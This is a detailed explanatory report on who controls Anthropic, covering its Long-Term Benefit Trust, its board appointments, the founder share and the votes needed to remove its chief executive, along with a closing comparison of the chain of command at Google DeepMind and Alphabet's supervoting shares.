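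Anthropic said it went slowly because a young company often works best with few people to consult, and because a gradual start would leave room to correct mistakes in a structure nobody had tried before. The drawback was that founders and investors kept control of the board while Anthropic grew into one of the leading AI developers.

Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of the charter on the AI Lab Watch blog, found that the Trust must get five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, adds that the company must notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice gives the Trust no veto, so trustees who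 objected would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and five days is very little time to do either. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of comparable changes at OpenAI.

Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or where the effort would clearly exceed the benefit. As written, this right is broad, and broader than any OpenAI has published for most of the Foundation's directors.

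The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Anthropic stated in its prospectus for the November 2026 listing. In 2023 it had said only that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in such matters. Class T stock also carries no general shareholder vote (cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so the trustees can change things at Anthropic only through the directors they choose.

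### How trustees get their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult the directors and chief executive and consider their views. Amodei therefore has a formal say, but no veto, in who chooses most of the board that supervises him.

Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present this as accountability, because the other trustees must reconsider each appointment every year. Short terms also make it easy to drop a trustee quietly. A trustee who wanted to confront management would need the other trustees' support within months, and they would have been hearing management's views on who should serve. Short terms could equally help a determined majority remove a passive trustee. Nothing in the public record shows either happening.

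### The directors the Trust has appointed

The Trust was slow to use its main power:

| Seat | When the Trust could fill it | Who filled it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Autumn 2023 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, in May 2024 |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025 |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, in February 2026 |
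| Fourth | After the board grew from five seats to seven | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026 |

Anthropic did not say in its announcement that the Trust had chosen Liddell, but loops inferred it by elimination. Ordinary shareholders elect two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. Holders of voting preferred stock, which investors buy in private funding rounds, elected Yasmin Razavi. That leaves four seats for the Trust, so Liddell must hold one of them.

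The third seat is the hardest to explain. The Trust could have chosen a majority of the board from November 2024, but it made no appointment to a third seat for 15 months. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), who was unsure of the source, suggested that Daniela Amodei's seat passed to the Trust in November 2024 and the trustees left her in it. If that is right, one of the three directors accountable to the Trust was for a while Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

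These delays broke no published deadline. The charter gave the Trust the right to appoint directors from certain dates, and a careful search can take months. Good candidates may also need time to resolve a conflict of interest. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it announced on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority. But delays of ten months for the second seat and 15 for the third do not suggest that the trustees felt much urgency about getting control.

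The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026. According to loops, he presumably left because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. His resignation left six directors, three from the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive had an extra vote to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei would have won if the board had split evenly over, say, the launch of a model. The trustees, who alone had the right to fill the seat, could have prevented this by doing so.

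The Trust has chosen experienced executives, none of whom is a specialist in AI safety. The board had previously included Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research. Anthropic announced his departure on the same day as Kreps's appointment. Experience of running large companies helps directors supervise a chief executive, and outside directors can hire technical advisers. But a director who can't judge a safety evaluation will find it hard to tell Amodei that he has misread one.

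Directors appointed by the Trust hold several posts from which they could supervise management. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. According to the same report, because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on that committee. OpenAI's equivalent committee must consist entirely of independent directors.

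The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, but there is no sign that Amodei objected to any of the four it chose. The trustees are not known to have removed a director.

### Turnover among the trustees

Two of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had a strong background in AI risk. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments. The other three were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson of the effective altruism organisation Effective Ventures US.

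| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first five trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves for the US AI Safety Institute | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
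| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins | 4 |

The Trust has not had all five members since December 2023, and for 14 months it had only three. Shah is the only original trustee still serving. Christiano, whom Anthropic picked to help choose its directors, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which supervises Anthropic's main competitor.

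The Trust has not replaced the expertise it lost when Matheny and Christiano left. The current trustees know a lot about global health, national security, economics and physics, all of which matter if AI changes the world as much as Anthropic expects, but none of them has made a career of studying how an AI system might escape human control. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded that the Trust still looked like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. That criticism seems fair, and it is more serious if the trustees are supposed to recognise a dangerous decision when management shows it to them than if they see their job as choosing good directors.

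Cuéllar's departure raises a different problem because, within about seven months, he went from helping to choose Amodei's supervisors to working for the company Amodei runs. When he joined the trust in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) said he would return to Stanford University that July to run two academic programmes. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that in August he instead became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

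The rule against trustees owning equity is meant to keep them from profiting by going easy on the company, but it doesn't cover jobs they take there later. A senior job at Anthropic could be worth far more than a trustee is likely to earn elsewhere by being independent. There is no evidence that Cuéllar did anything improper or that he was discussing the job while he made decisions as a trustee. But the remaining trustees have now seen that a trustee can go on to work for the company. A waiting period between leaving the Trust and joining Anthropic would be a simple fix, but the company has not announced one.

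### Who decides whether to release a model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for dangerous capabilities. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who makes sure the company follows the policy, decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the Trust their decision and the evidence behind it, including a report on what the model could do and, if it needed stronger protections, a report on the safeguards. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

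Stein-Perlman quotes an earlier version of the policy that required the officer to report to the board and the Trust every quarter on how the company was carrying it out, "explicitly noting any deficiencies". This gave trustees regular information that did not depend on their knowing what to ask. But the officer is an Anthropic employee, so the trustees still relied on the company to describe its own failures.

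| Who | Part in a release under the 2024 policy |
|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide |
| Board of directors | Receives the decision and reports beforehand; can forbid the release by majority vote, as any board can |
| The Trust | Receives the same material beforehand; no vote on the release |

Anthropic's trustees, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, cannot halt a release themselves. They would have to persuade a majority of the company's directors to halt it, or replace directors who refused, before the launch. A full set of four Trust directors could outvote the other three directors, but the Trust directors could not do so when there were only three of them.

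Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important company decisions. This is loosely true because directors who answer to the Trust can vote down a proposal, and Class T stock gives some protection against changes to the Trust's own rights. But it does not mean that the trustees can veto a model.

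The best-known claim about the Trust's influence is a *Financial Times* report that trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, a model the company at first made available only to a limited group of users. If the report is right, the trustees were involved in one of Anthropic's more important safety decisions, and management listened to them.

This still did not test the Trust's power, because Anthropic's management accepted the advice. The public account does not establish that Amodei had wanted a wider release, so the trustees may have changed his mind or endorsed a plan he already favoured. Either way, the trustees did not have to replace a director, and the board did not have to overrule anyone. The Trust's power would have been tested if Amodei had decided to release Mythos widely and the Trust's directors had tried to stop him.

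Trustees can disagree with the company in public. Anthropic intends to publish a Public Benefit Report every year, and the 2026 report ends with a commentary from the Trust. A critical commentary would embarrass a company that advertises its governance, but it would probably appear long after the decision that prompted it.

### The argument that the Trust is powerless

In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on his AI Lab Watch blog, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which it called a "failsafe" for an experimental design. But it had not said how large the supermajority had to be or published the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' powers.

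Even if shareholders never used such a power, trustees who knew that investors could abolish their role might avoid provoking them. Stein-Perlman also treated the secrecy as evidence, because he could not see why publishing a few percentages would hurt Anthropic unless they made the Trust look weak. He accepted that somebody may need to be able to step in if trustees behave badly, so he did not argue for the Trust to have as much power as possible. He complained that outsiders could not tell who could step in or how easily.

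Weeks later he obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and found some of the missing numbers in it. Shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's provisions by either of two routes:

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by class | A majority of the founders' voting common shares, of the Series A preferred shares, and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
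| One combined vote, excluding Class T | 75% of votes | 85% of votes |

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also required at least 75% of the board to support such a change. That means four votes on a board of five or six on a board of seven, so in either case two directors loyal to the Trust could block it.

Vacancies made this protection weaker than it looked from the percentages. Before Hastings joined in May 2025, the board had four members, and Kreps was the only one the Trust had picked. If the rule counted only serving directors, the other three, the Amodeis and Razavi, made up exactly 75% and could have given the board's consent without him. They would still have needed the shareholders' consent, and nobody is known to have tried this.

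Amazon and Google, which had together invested about $6 billion, seemed the shareholders most likely to revolt. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that they could not because neither company owned voting shares. They could not elect directors, and their shares would not count towards any supermajority. The same was true of the Series B shares, many of which the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought. This is a good answer to the fear that Amazon and Google could abolish the Trust, but it leaves open who did hold the votes. Non-voting shares also reduce the number of people needed to reach 85% of the voting shares.

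The founders could not change the Trust alone through the class-by-class route, but anyone else using that route needed the agreement of most founders. The people the Trust was supposed to check therefore had partial control over the override.

Morley and colleagues had defended the failsafe in 2023, before Stein-Perlman wrote. They argued that a novel structure needs some way to correct mistakes, and that an override becomes harder as the stakes rise because the required majority grows as the Trust gains power. They also described a clause that lets the company and certain long-standing shareholders enforce the Trust Agreement, which Stein-Perlman feared could be an indirect way to control the trustees. The more ordinary explanation is that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue trustees who break its rules, so Delaware law lets the agreement name somebody else to do it. On that reading,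 shareholders could sue the trustees for ignoring the Trust's purpose but not for making a decision that cost shareholders money.

Israel's other reassurances were less helpful to the Trust's reputation. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Israel whether Anthropic could face the same crisis. He answered that "what happened at OpenAI can't happen to us". One reason he gave was that directors chosen by the Trust owe the same duties to shareholders as Anthropic's other directors, unlike the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. *Time* concluded that the directors chosen by the Trust would face similar incentives to the rest of the board and probably could not do anything as drastic as what OpenAI's board did.

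That conclusion goes too far. All Anthropic's directors have the same legal duties, but those duties let them weigh the mission against profit, and their incentives differ. Amodei has a founder's fortune in the company, while the trustees can remove Hastings or Narasimhan from the board. The directors' duties would not stop a majority of them from dismissing a chief executive they no longer trusted. However, investors and staff will be less prepared to accept a dismissal if they believe it cannot happen. Opposition from both groups helped force OpenAI's board to reinstate Sam Altman days after dismissing him in 2023.

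Other doubts about the Trust's formal powers lasted longer. A later version of the charter required either the investors' director or at least 61% of the board to approve certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement. On a board of five, 61% means four votes, so three Trust directors could not have approved those matters alone. It was not public whether the list included dismissing the chief executive. Anthropic had removed the clause from the charter by autumn 2026, but loops thought the investors' director probably kept some rights under the unpublished agreement.

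On loops's reading, shareholders could not use that newer charter to override the Trust, because converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's own consent as well as a supermajority. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar protection in the 2024 text, found it hard to reconcile with the override thresholds, and set it aside. Neither writer is a corporate lawyer. If loops is right, the failsafe had to be in the Trust Agreement. Morley and colleagues say the agreement and the charter use the same amendment procedures, so the thresholds may well be the same too, but that is an inference. The Trust also appears to have signed a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom it can appoint.

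The 2024 argument that investors could easily strip the Trust of its powers looks wrong for the period before the listing, because Amazon and Google had no votes and, from November 2025, an override needed very large majorities. A weaker version of the argument holds up better, because as late as October 2026, shortly before the company filed its prospectus publicly, outsiders could not read the agreement that defined the Trust, and the trustees had never used their powers in a dispute with management. The rules for overriding the Trust changed again with the listing, when the co-founders also received a share carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

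## Anthropic's founder share and the votes to remove Dario Amodei

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in the public offering and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The new investors got very little say over who runs the company. Under a new charter that came with the listing, seven co-founders control most shareholder votes, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects four of the seven directors.

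The most direct way to dismiss Dario Amodei is a vote by those four directors. The founders can't outvote them on the board but may be able to end the Trust that chose them. No attempt to remove Amodei is publicly known, under this charter or any earlier one.

### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
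| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes four directors; no general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. Class F, the founder share, carries a majority of that vote by itself, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

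The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth more than $20 billion. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven founders own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and each could keep a say over the founder share with only 2% of their current holding. If all seven gave away the other 98%, they would control 50.1% of the general vote with about 0.2% of the stock.

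Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than the seven founders combined. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, based on the final prospectus. Both hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. The stock that Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies bought in the private sale is also Class N. These shares generally convert to Class A when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets a vote but only joins the group that shares 49.9% of the votes.

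### How the founders vote their share

Founder LLC holds the founder share. Its members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, but Anthropic said it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

At least four of the seven founder members must agree on how to vote the share. If they can't, its votes are split the same way as public shareholders' Class A votes.

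Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes, and he and his sister together need two more for a majority. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

The arrangement gives Amodei's co-founders a check on him. Four of them could use the founder share to vote him off the board. They could also elect three directors who wanted a new chief executive, and would then need only one of the Trust's directors to dismiss him. Either move would take a serious falling-out, because the group left OpenAI together in 2020 and has stayed united since. But the co-founders work with him every day, so they are best placed to know if something has gone wrong.

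The founder share lapses once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. Reuters reported that an earlier draft counted "co-founders or their successors", which could make the share last considerably longer than the founders' careers. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left.

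Public shareholders would gain little power when the founder share ends. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors on such a board only for cause. An outside investor who wanted a new chief executive would need years to replace many directors, and the Trust would still elect most of them.

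### Counting the votes on the board

Suppose the Trust has filled all four of its seats and those four directors vote to remove Dario Amodei. He loses by four votes to three even if the other three directors, who include him and Daniela Amodei, all support him.

He would keep his job in some other circumstances:

| Who attends | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven directors | 4 | 3 | Dismissed |
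| All seven, but one Class T director backs Amodei | 3 | 4 | Stays |
| Six, with one Class T seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Stays |
| Five, with the same vacancy and Amodei out of the room | 3 | 2 | Dismissed |
| Three, because Amodei's side stays away during the vacancy | None | None | No valid meeting, so he stays |

These results assume Delaware's default rules, including a quorum of four. Anthropic could have adopted stricter rules for dismissing a chief executive.

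The vacancy is realistic, since the seat that Jay Kreps gave up in May was still empty on 7 October, six weeks before the listing. With only three directors, the Trust's side would need Amodei's cooperation to remove him. If he left the room because the vote concerned his own job, three votes would be a majority of the five directors remaining. If he stayed and abstained, three would be only half of those present, and the motion would fail. His side could also prevent a meeting by not attending, whereas four Class T directors would make a quorum by themselves.

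It is unclear whether the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, which loops found in the earlier charter, still exists after the listing. It would make little difference in a vote to dismiss Amodei. He probably couldn't use it, because he would have an obvious conflict of interest, and he wouldn't need it, because a tied motion fails anyway.

The rule would help Amodei more when management needed the board to approve something, such as a looser safety policy. The trustees could prevent both kinds of tie by keeping all four seats filled.

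They may not be entirely free to do so. Zinner reports that one of the four Class T seats requires an approval beyond the Trust's own choice. If the founders or the directors they elect control that approval, they could limit the Trust to three directors of its own choosing, one short of a majority. If somebody independent of management controls it, the requirement threatens the Trust's majority much less. This requirement could matter more than the tie-break rule, because it could determine whether the Trust has a dependable majority.

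If a Class T director sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace that director and call for another vote. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, and if they choose directors the same way, three of the four current trustees would have to agree. In that case, dismissing Amodei would take the votes of three trustees and then four directors, and the founders can't vote out any of those seven.

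The same four directors could overrule Amodei on a single decision, such as a model launch, without removing him, but they would probably have to take the initiative. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

### What a dismissed Amodei would keep

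If the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would remain a director unless he had agreed to resign from the board in that event. He holds one of the three seats that shareholders fill in the general vote. His fellow directors can't remove him, and the Trust can remove only Class T directors. At the next election, the founder share's votes alone could give him another term. By contrast, Altman lost his job and his board seat at once in 2023 because the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could remove one another.

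If the board dismissed Amodei, whether he kept his vote in Founder LLC would depend on its reason. According to Ya Libnan, a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". That list doesn't include dismissal without cause, so if the directors dismissed Amodei simply because they had lost confidence in him, he would probably keep one of the seven votes on the founder share.

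In executive contracts, "cause" usually means something like fraud, a serious crime or gross neglect of duty, though Anthropic's definition may differ. A complaint like the one against Altman, that he had not been consistently candid with the board, might not qualify. If the directors alleged cause, Amodei would have good reason to fight it in court, and a ruling could take months. Until then, the two sides might dispute who was entitled to direct 50.1% of the general vote.

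Removing Dario Amodei from Founder LLC would not necessarily weaken his supporters there, because six members would remain and a majority would still be four. If they split three to three, the founder share would follow the public shareholders' votes.

### How the founders could respond

The founders could not vote out the four directors who had dismissed Amodei, because the founder share gives them no vote on Class T seats. Even if they filled the other three seats with his supporters, those directors would be outnumbered four to three. To reinstate him by formal means, the founders would have to either persuade one of the four to change sides or take away the Trust's power to fill those four seats.

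NPR reports that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. The founders normally need only four votes to direct their share, but here any one of them could block the dissolution by refusing.

Each founder now has a guaranteed veto over changes to the charter's provisions on the Trust, and the shareholder vote requires only a simple majority. Before the listing, no single founder had a guaranteed veto, but a change required much larger shareholder majorities and the approval of three-quarters of the board.

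If the founder share counts towards that majority, its 50.1% is enough, and the seven founders could end the Trust without anybody else's consent if they all agreed. If only Class A shares count, the founders would have roughly 15% of the votes. Employees might have another 23%, based on NPR's estimate that they hold $232 billion of equity, although some of that may not carry votes yet. The two groups would then also need votes from outside investors.

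Employees may instead have a separate vote through Class E, which Anthropic created for employees other than the co-founders to vote only on "certain limited matters". Ending the Trust would be an obvious candidate. If it is one of those matters, the staff could block the founders from abolishing the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees", and Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, described the same alliance to NPR. However, NPR's description of the threshold does not mention a separate employee vote, so the role of Class E is an inference.

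If the founders succeeded, the general vote would presumably also fill the Trust's four seats, so the founder share would control the election of the whole board. The directors would still have to balance profit against Anthropic's public benefit, because that duty does not depend on the Trust. But the founders could choose directors who agreed with them about what the duty required.

They probably couldn't do all this in a weekend. Delaware law normally requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, and a listed company usually has to send its shareholders a formal statement about the vote first. If ending the Trust's rights meant amending the charter, Delaware law would also normally require the board to approve the amendment before shareholders voted, and the Trust's four directors could refuse. If the Trust's own agreement contains the power to dissolve it, as loops suspected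 before the listing, the founders might not need the board's approval.

Informal pressure would be much faster. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, Brown manages its computing capacity, and Olah leads important research. If they threatened to leave and take staff with them, the Class T directors would face much the same pressure as OpenAI's board did in November 2023, when OpenAI reinstated Altman before any shareholder meeting could have taken place.

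Anthropic's founders would have more to lose by resigning than OpenAI's executives did, because a founder who quits can lose membership of Founder LLC. If five of them left and stayed away for 90 days, the founder share would lapse. The founders could threaten to resign, hoping they would never have to, but the directors would know how much power the founders would lose by leaving.

The staff's interests are harder to predict. NPR reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price. If Amodei's dismissal lowered the share price by 10%, their holdings would lose about $23 billion in value. That might lead them to demand his return, as OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's, but a mass walkout would probably lower the price further.

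Anthropic's suppliers could also put pressure on the board, even though their shares carry no general vote. Google still has an agreement to provide up to $10 billion of further financing, subject to conditions, and Anthropic depends on several of its investors for chips and computing capacity. Zinner cautions that such contracts don't show that any supplier has used them to influence the company. A new chief executive could pay the bills for some time without a supplier's goodwill, since Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September.

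### The case for the founder share

Supporters of the founder share argue that it protects Anthropic's mission from investors. If a chief executive delays a profitable model for safety reasons, the share price may fall, and shareholders with enough votes could then replace the directors who supported the delay. Anthropic warned investors in its draft filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. With 50.1% of the general vote, the founders can make such decisions without worrying about losing their three seats at the next election.

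The founders could not have kept that influence through ordinary shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that they had divided their ownership fairly evenly, leaving each with a modest stake. Even their combined tenth of the company would have given them limited voting power once it had public shareholders.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was asking existing shareholders to approve the plan. People who bought stock at the listing could read about the arrangement first, and many evidently thought the shares were worth having anyway.

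Unequal voting rights are also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This should reassure investors a little, though companies in high demand among investors are also the ones that can insist on unequal votes. These returns are not evidence about whether founders make safer decisions.

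The argument's main weakness is that the Trust already protects Anthropic from investors. Even if public shareholders elected all three other directors, they could not get a majority of the board while the Trust filled its four seats. The founder share adds protection in other votes, such as one on selling the company. It also keeps the Amodeis on the board for as long as most of the founders want them there. That may be good for continuity, but it does more to protect the founders' own position than to keep investors from taking over.

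The voting rules inside Founder LLC are a better defence of the design. Amodei can't direct the share alone, a split among the founders gives the decision to the public, and one dissenting founder can stop the others from dissolving the Trust. These protections work best if the founders are willing to disagree with one another on important decisions.

### The case against it

The founder share also entrenches insiders. Shareholders other than the founders own about nine-tenths of the company and bear most of the financial risk of the founders' decisions, but their votes can't replace even one director against the founders' wishes. The May 2026 paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* made a broader version of this objection before the details of the founder share were public. It criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much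 of the investors' profit to sacrifice. It identifies only one earlier use of such guardians, at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and considers that a failure.

Tallarita has almost the opposite concern, that the trustees could lose to people with a large financial interest in the company. He gave NPR the example of a dispute over whether to release a very advanced model or hold it back for a couple of months of extra tests. If the trustees wanted to wait, he said, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". He also expects investors to apply pressure when a decision made for safety reasons lowers the share price.

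The founders are guardians of the mission whom nobody outside the company elected, and each has a stake worth more than $20 billion. Their pledge to give away 80% of it reduces what they personally stand to gain, but the charities they support would still benefit from a higher share price. A founder who sincerely believed that a delay was unnecessary could also become much richer by avoiding it.

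Tallarita's scenario would be difficult to carry out in a dispute over a two-month delay for extra tests. All seven founders would have to agree, and the tests might be nearly finished by the time they had organised the vote. The threat of a vote could work sooner. Trustees who knew that the founders were united might choose more accommodating directors, or let a launch go ahead, to preserve the Trust for a bigger dispute later. Outsiders would have trouble distinguishing such concessions from ordinary agreement.

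Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangements "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but describes the choice of five trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thinks could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the Trust's independence. The arrangements now also depend on the founders' character, since the Trust can survive a confrontation with Amodei if just one of the other six founders is willing to defend it.

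At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. The trustees would need their power to act against him if he broke that promise, or if he sincerely thought a model was safe and they did not. In the second case, the other founders would probably find it especially hard to vote against him, because he would not have done anything they considered wrong.

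## Who can remove or overrule the head of Google DeepMind

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, can dismiss the head of Google DeepMind on his own, whereas removing Dario Amodei as Anthropic's chief executive would normally take the votes of four directors. Removing Pichai takes a majority of Alphabet's ten directors. Two of them, Google's co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have enough shareholder votes to replace the whole board.

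### The chain of command

Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the division as senior vice president in August 2026. Unlike Altman and Amodei, who answer to boards, he answers to a boss. There has been no publicly known change in his post, Pichai's post or the founders' control since he took over.

| Position | Holder | Who can remove the holder | How many must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | His superior, Pichai | One |
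| Chief executive of Google and Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | Alphabet's board | Six of ten directors, if all of them vote |
| Directors of Alphabet | Ten people, including Page, Brin and Pichai | Shareholders with a majority of the votes | Two, if Page and Brin agree |

A Google spokesperson said that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). That gives him the final say over Demis Hassabis, now the division's chair, but Pichai can still reverse his decisions.

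Pichai can also weaken the head of the division without dismissing anyone. In June 2025 he gave Kavukcuoglu, then Hassabis's chief technology officer, a second job as Google's chief AI architect. According to Reuters (2025), Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai in the new job and to Hassabis in the old one. Four people told Cai that in the following months some of DeepMind's leaders lost influence while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in shaping Gemini. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reported that a DeepMind engineer said the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

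Hassabis had much less authority by the time he gave up his title. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis had delegated some of this work himself, since two of Cai's sources said he had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after getting it started in 2023.

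### Alphabet's three classes of shares

Page and Brin control Alphabet through supervoting shares. Alphabet's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) gives each Class A share one vote and each Class B share ten, and the two classes vote together on the election of directors. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's proxy statement and voting results, gives the number of shares in each class on 6 April 2026:

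| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, publicly traded | 5.82 billion | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B, almost all held by insiders | 0.84 billion | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C, publicly traded and used to pay staff | 5.46 billion | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

The Class B shares carry about 8.36 billion of the 14.18 billion votes. Page has 27.4% of the total vote and Brin has 25.3%, or 52.7% together. Because each Class B share has ten votes, they need only about 747 million shares for that majority, roughly 6% of all the shares in the company.

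Neither founder has a majority alone. If they disagreed about a director, the other shareholders, who hold 47.3% of the votes, would decide. But those shareholders need at least one founder to join them to reach a majority of all the votes.

The founders' control has no time limit. A Class B share turns into a Class A share, and loses nine of its ten votes, if a founder sells it to an outsider. The same generally happens when its owner dies, although one founder can leave his votes to the other for up to nine months. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which have no votes, so new stock for employees doesn't dilute the founders' votes. DeepMind researchers therefore have no say in who runs Alphabet unless they buy Class A shares.

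### How a large outside majority lost in June 2026

Some shareholders have been trying for years to give every share one vote. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from the responsible-investor network PRI, reproduces an earlier version of their proposal, which asks the board to take "all practicable steps" towards equal voting and suggests phasing the change in over seven years. The board opposed the 2026 version, arguing that the present structure gives the company strategic flexibility and that shareholders have other safeguards.

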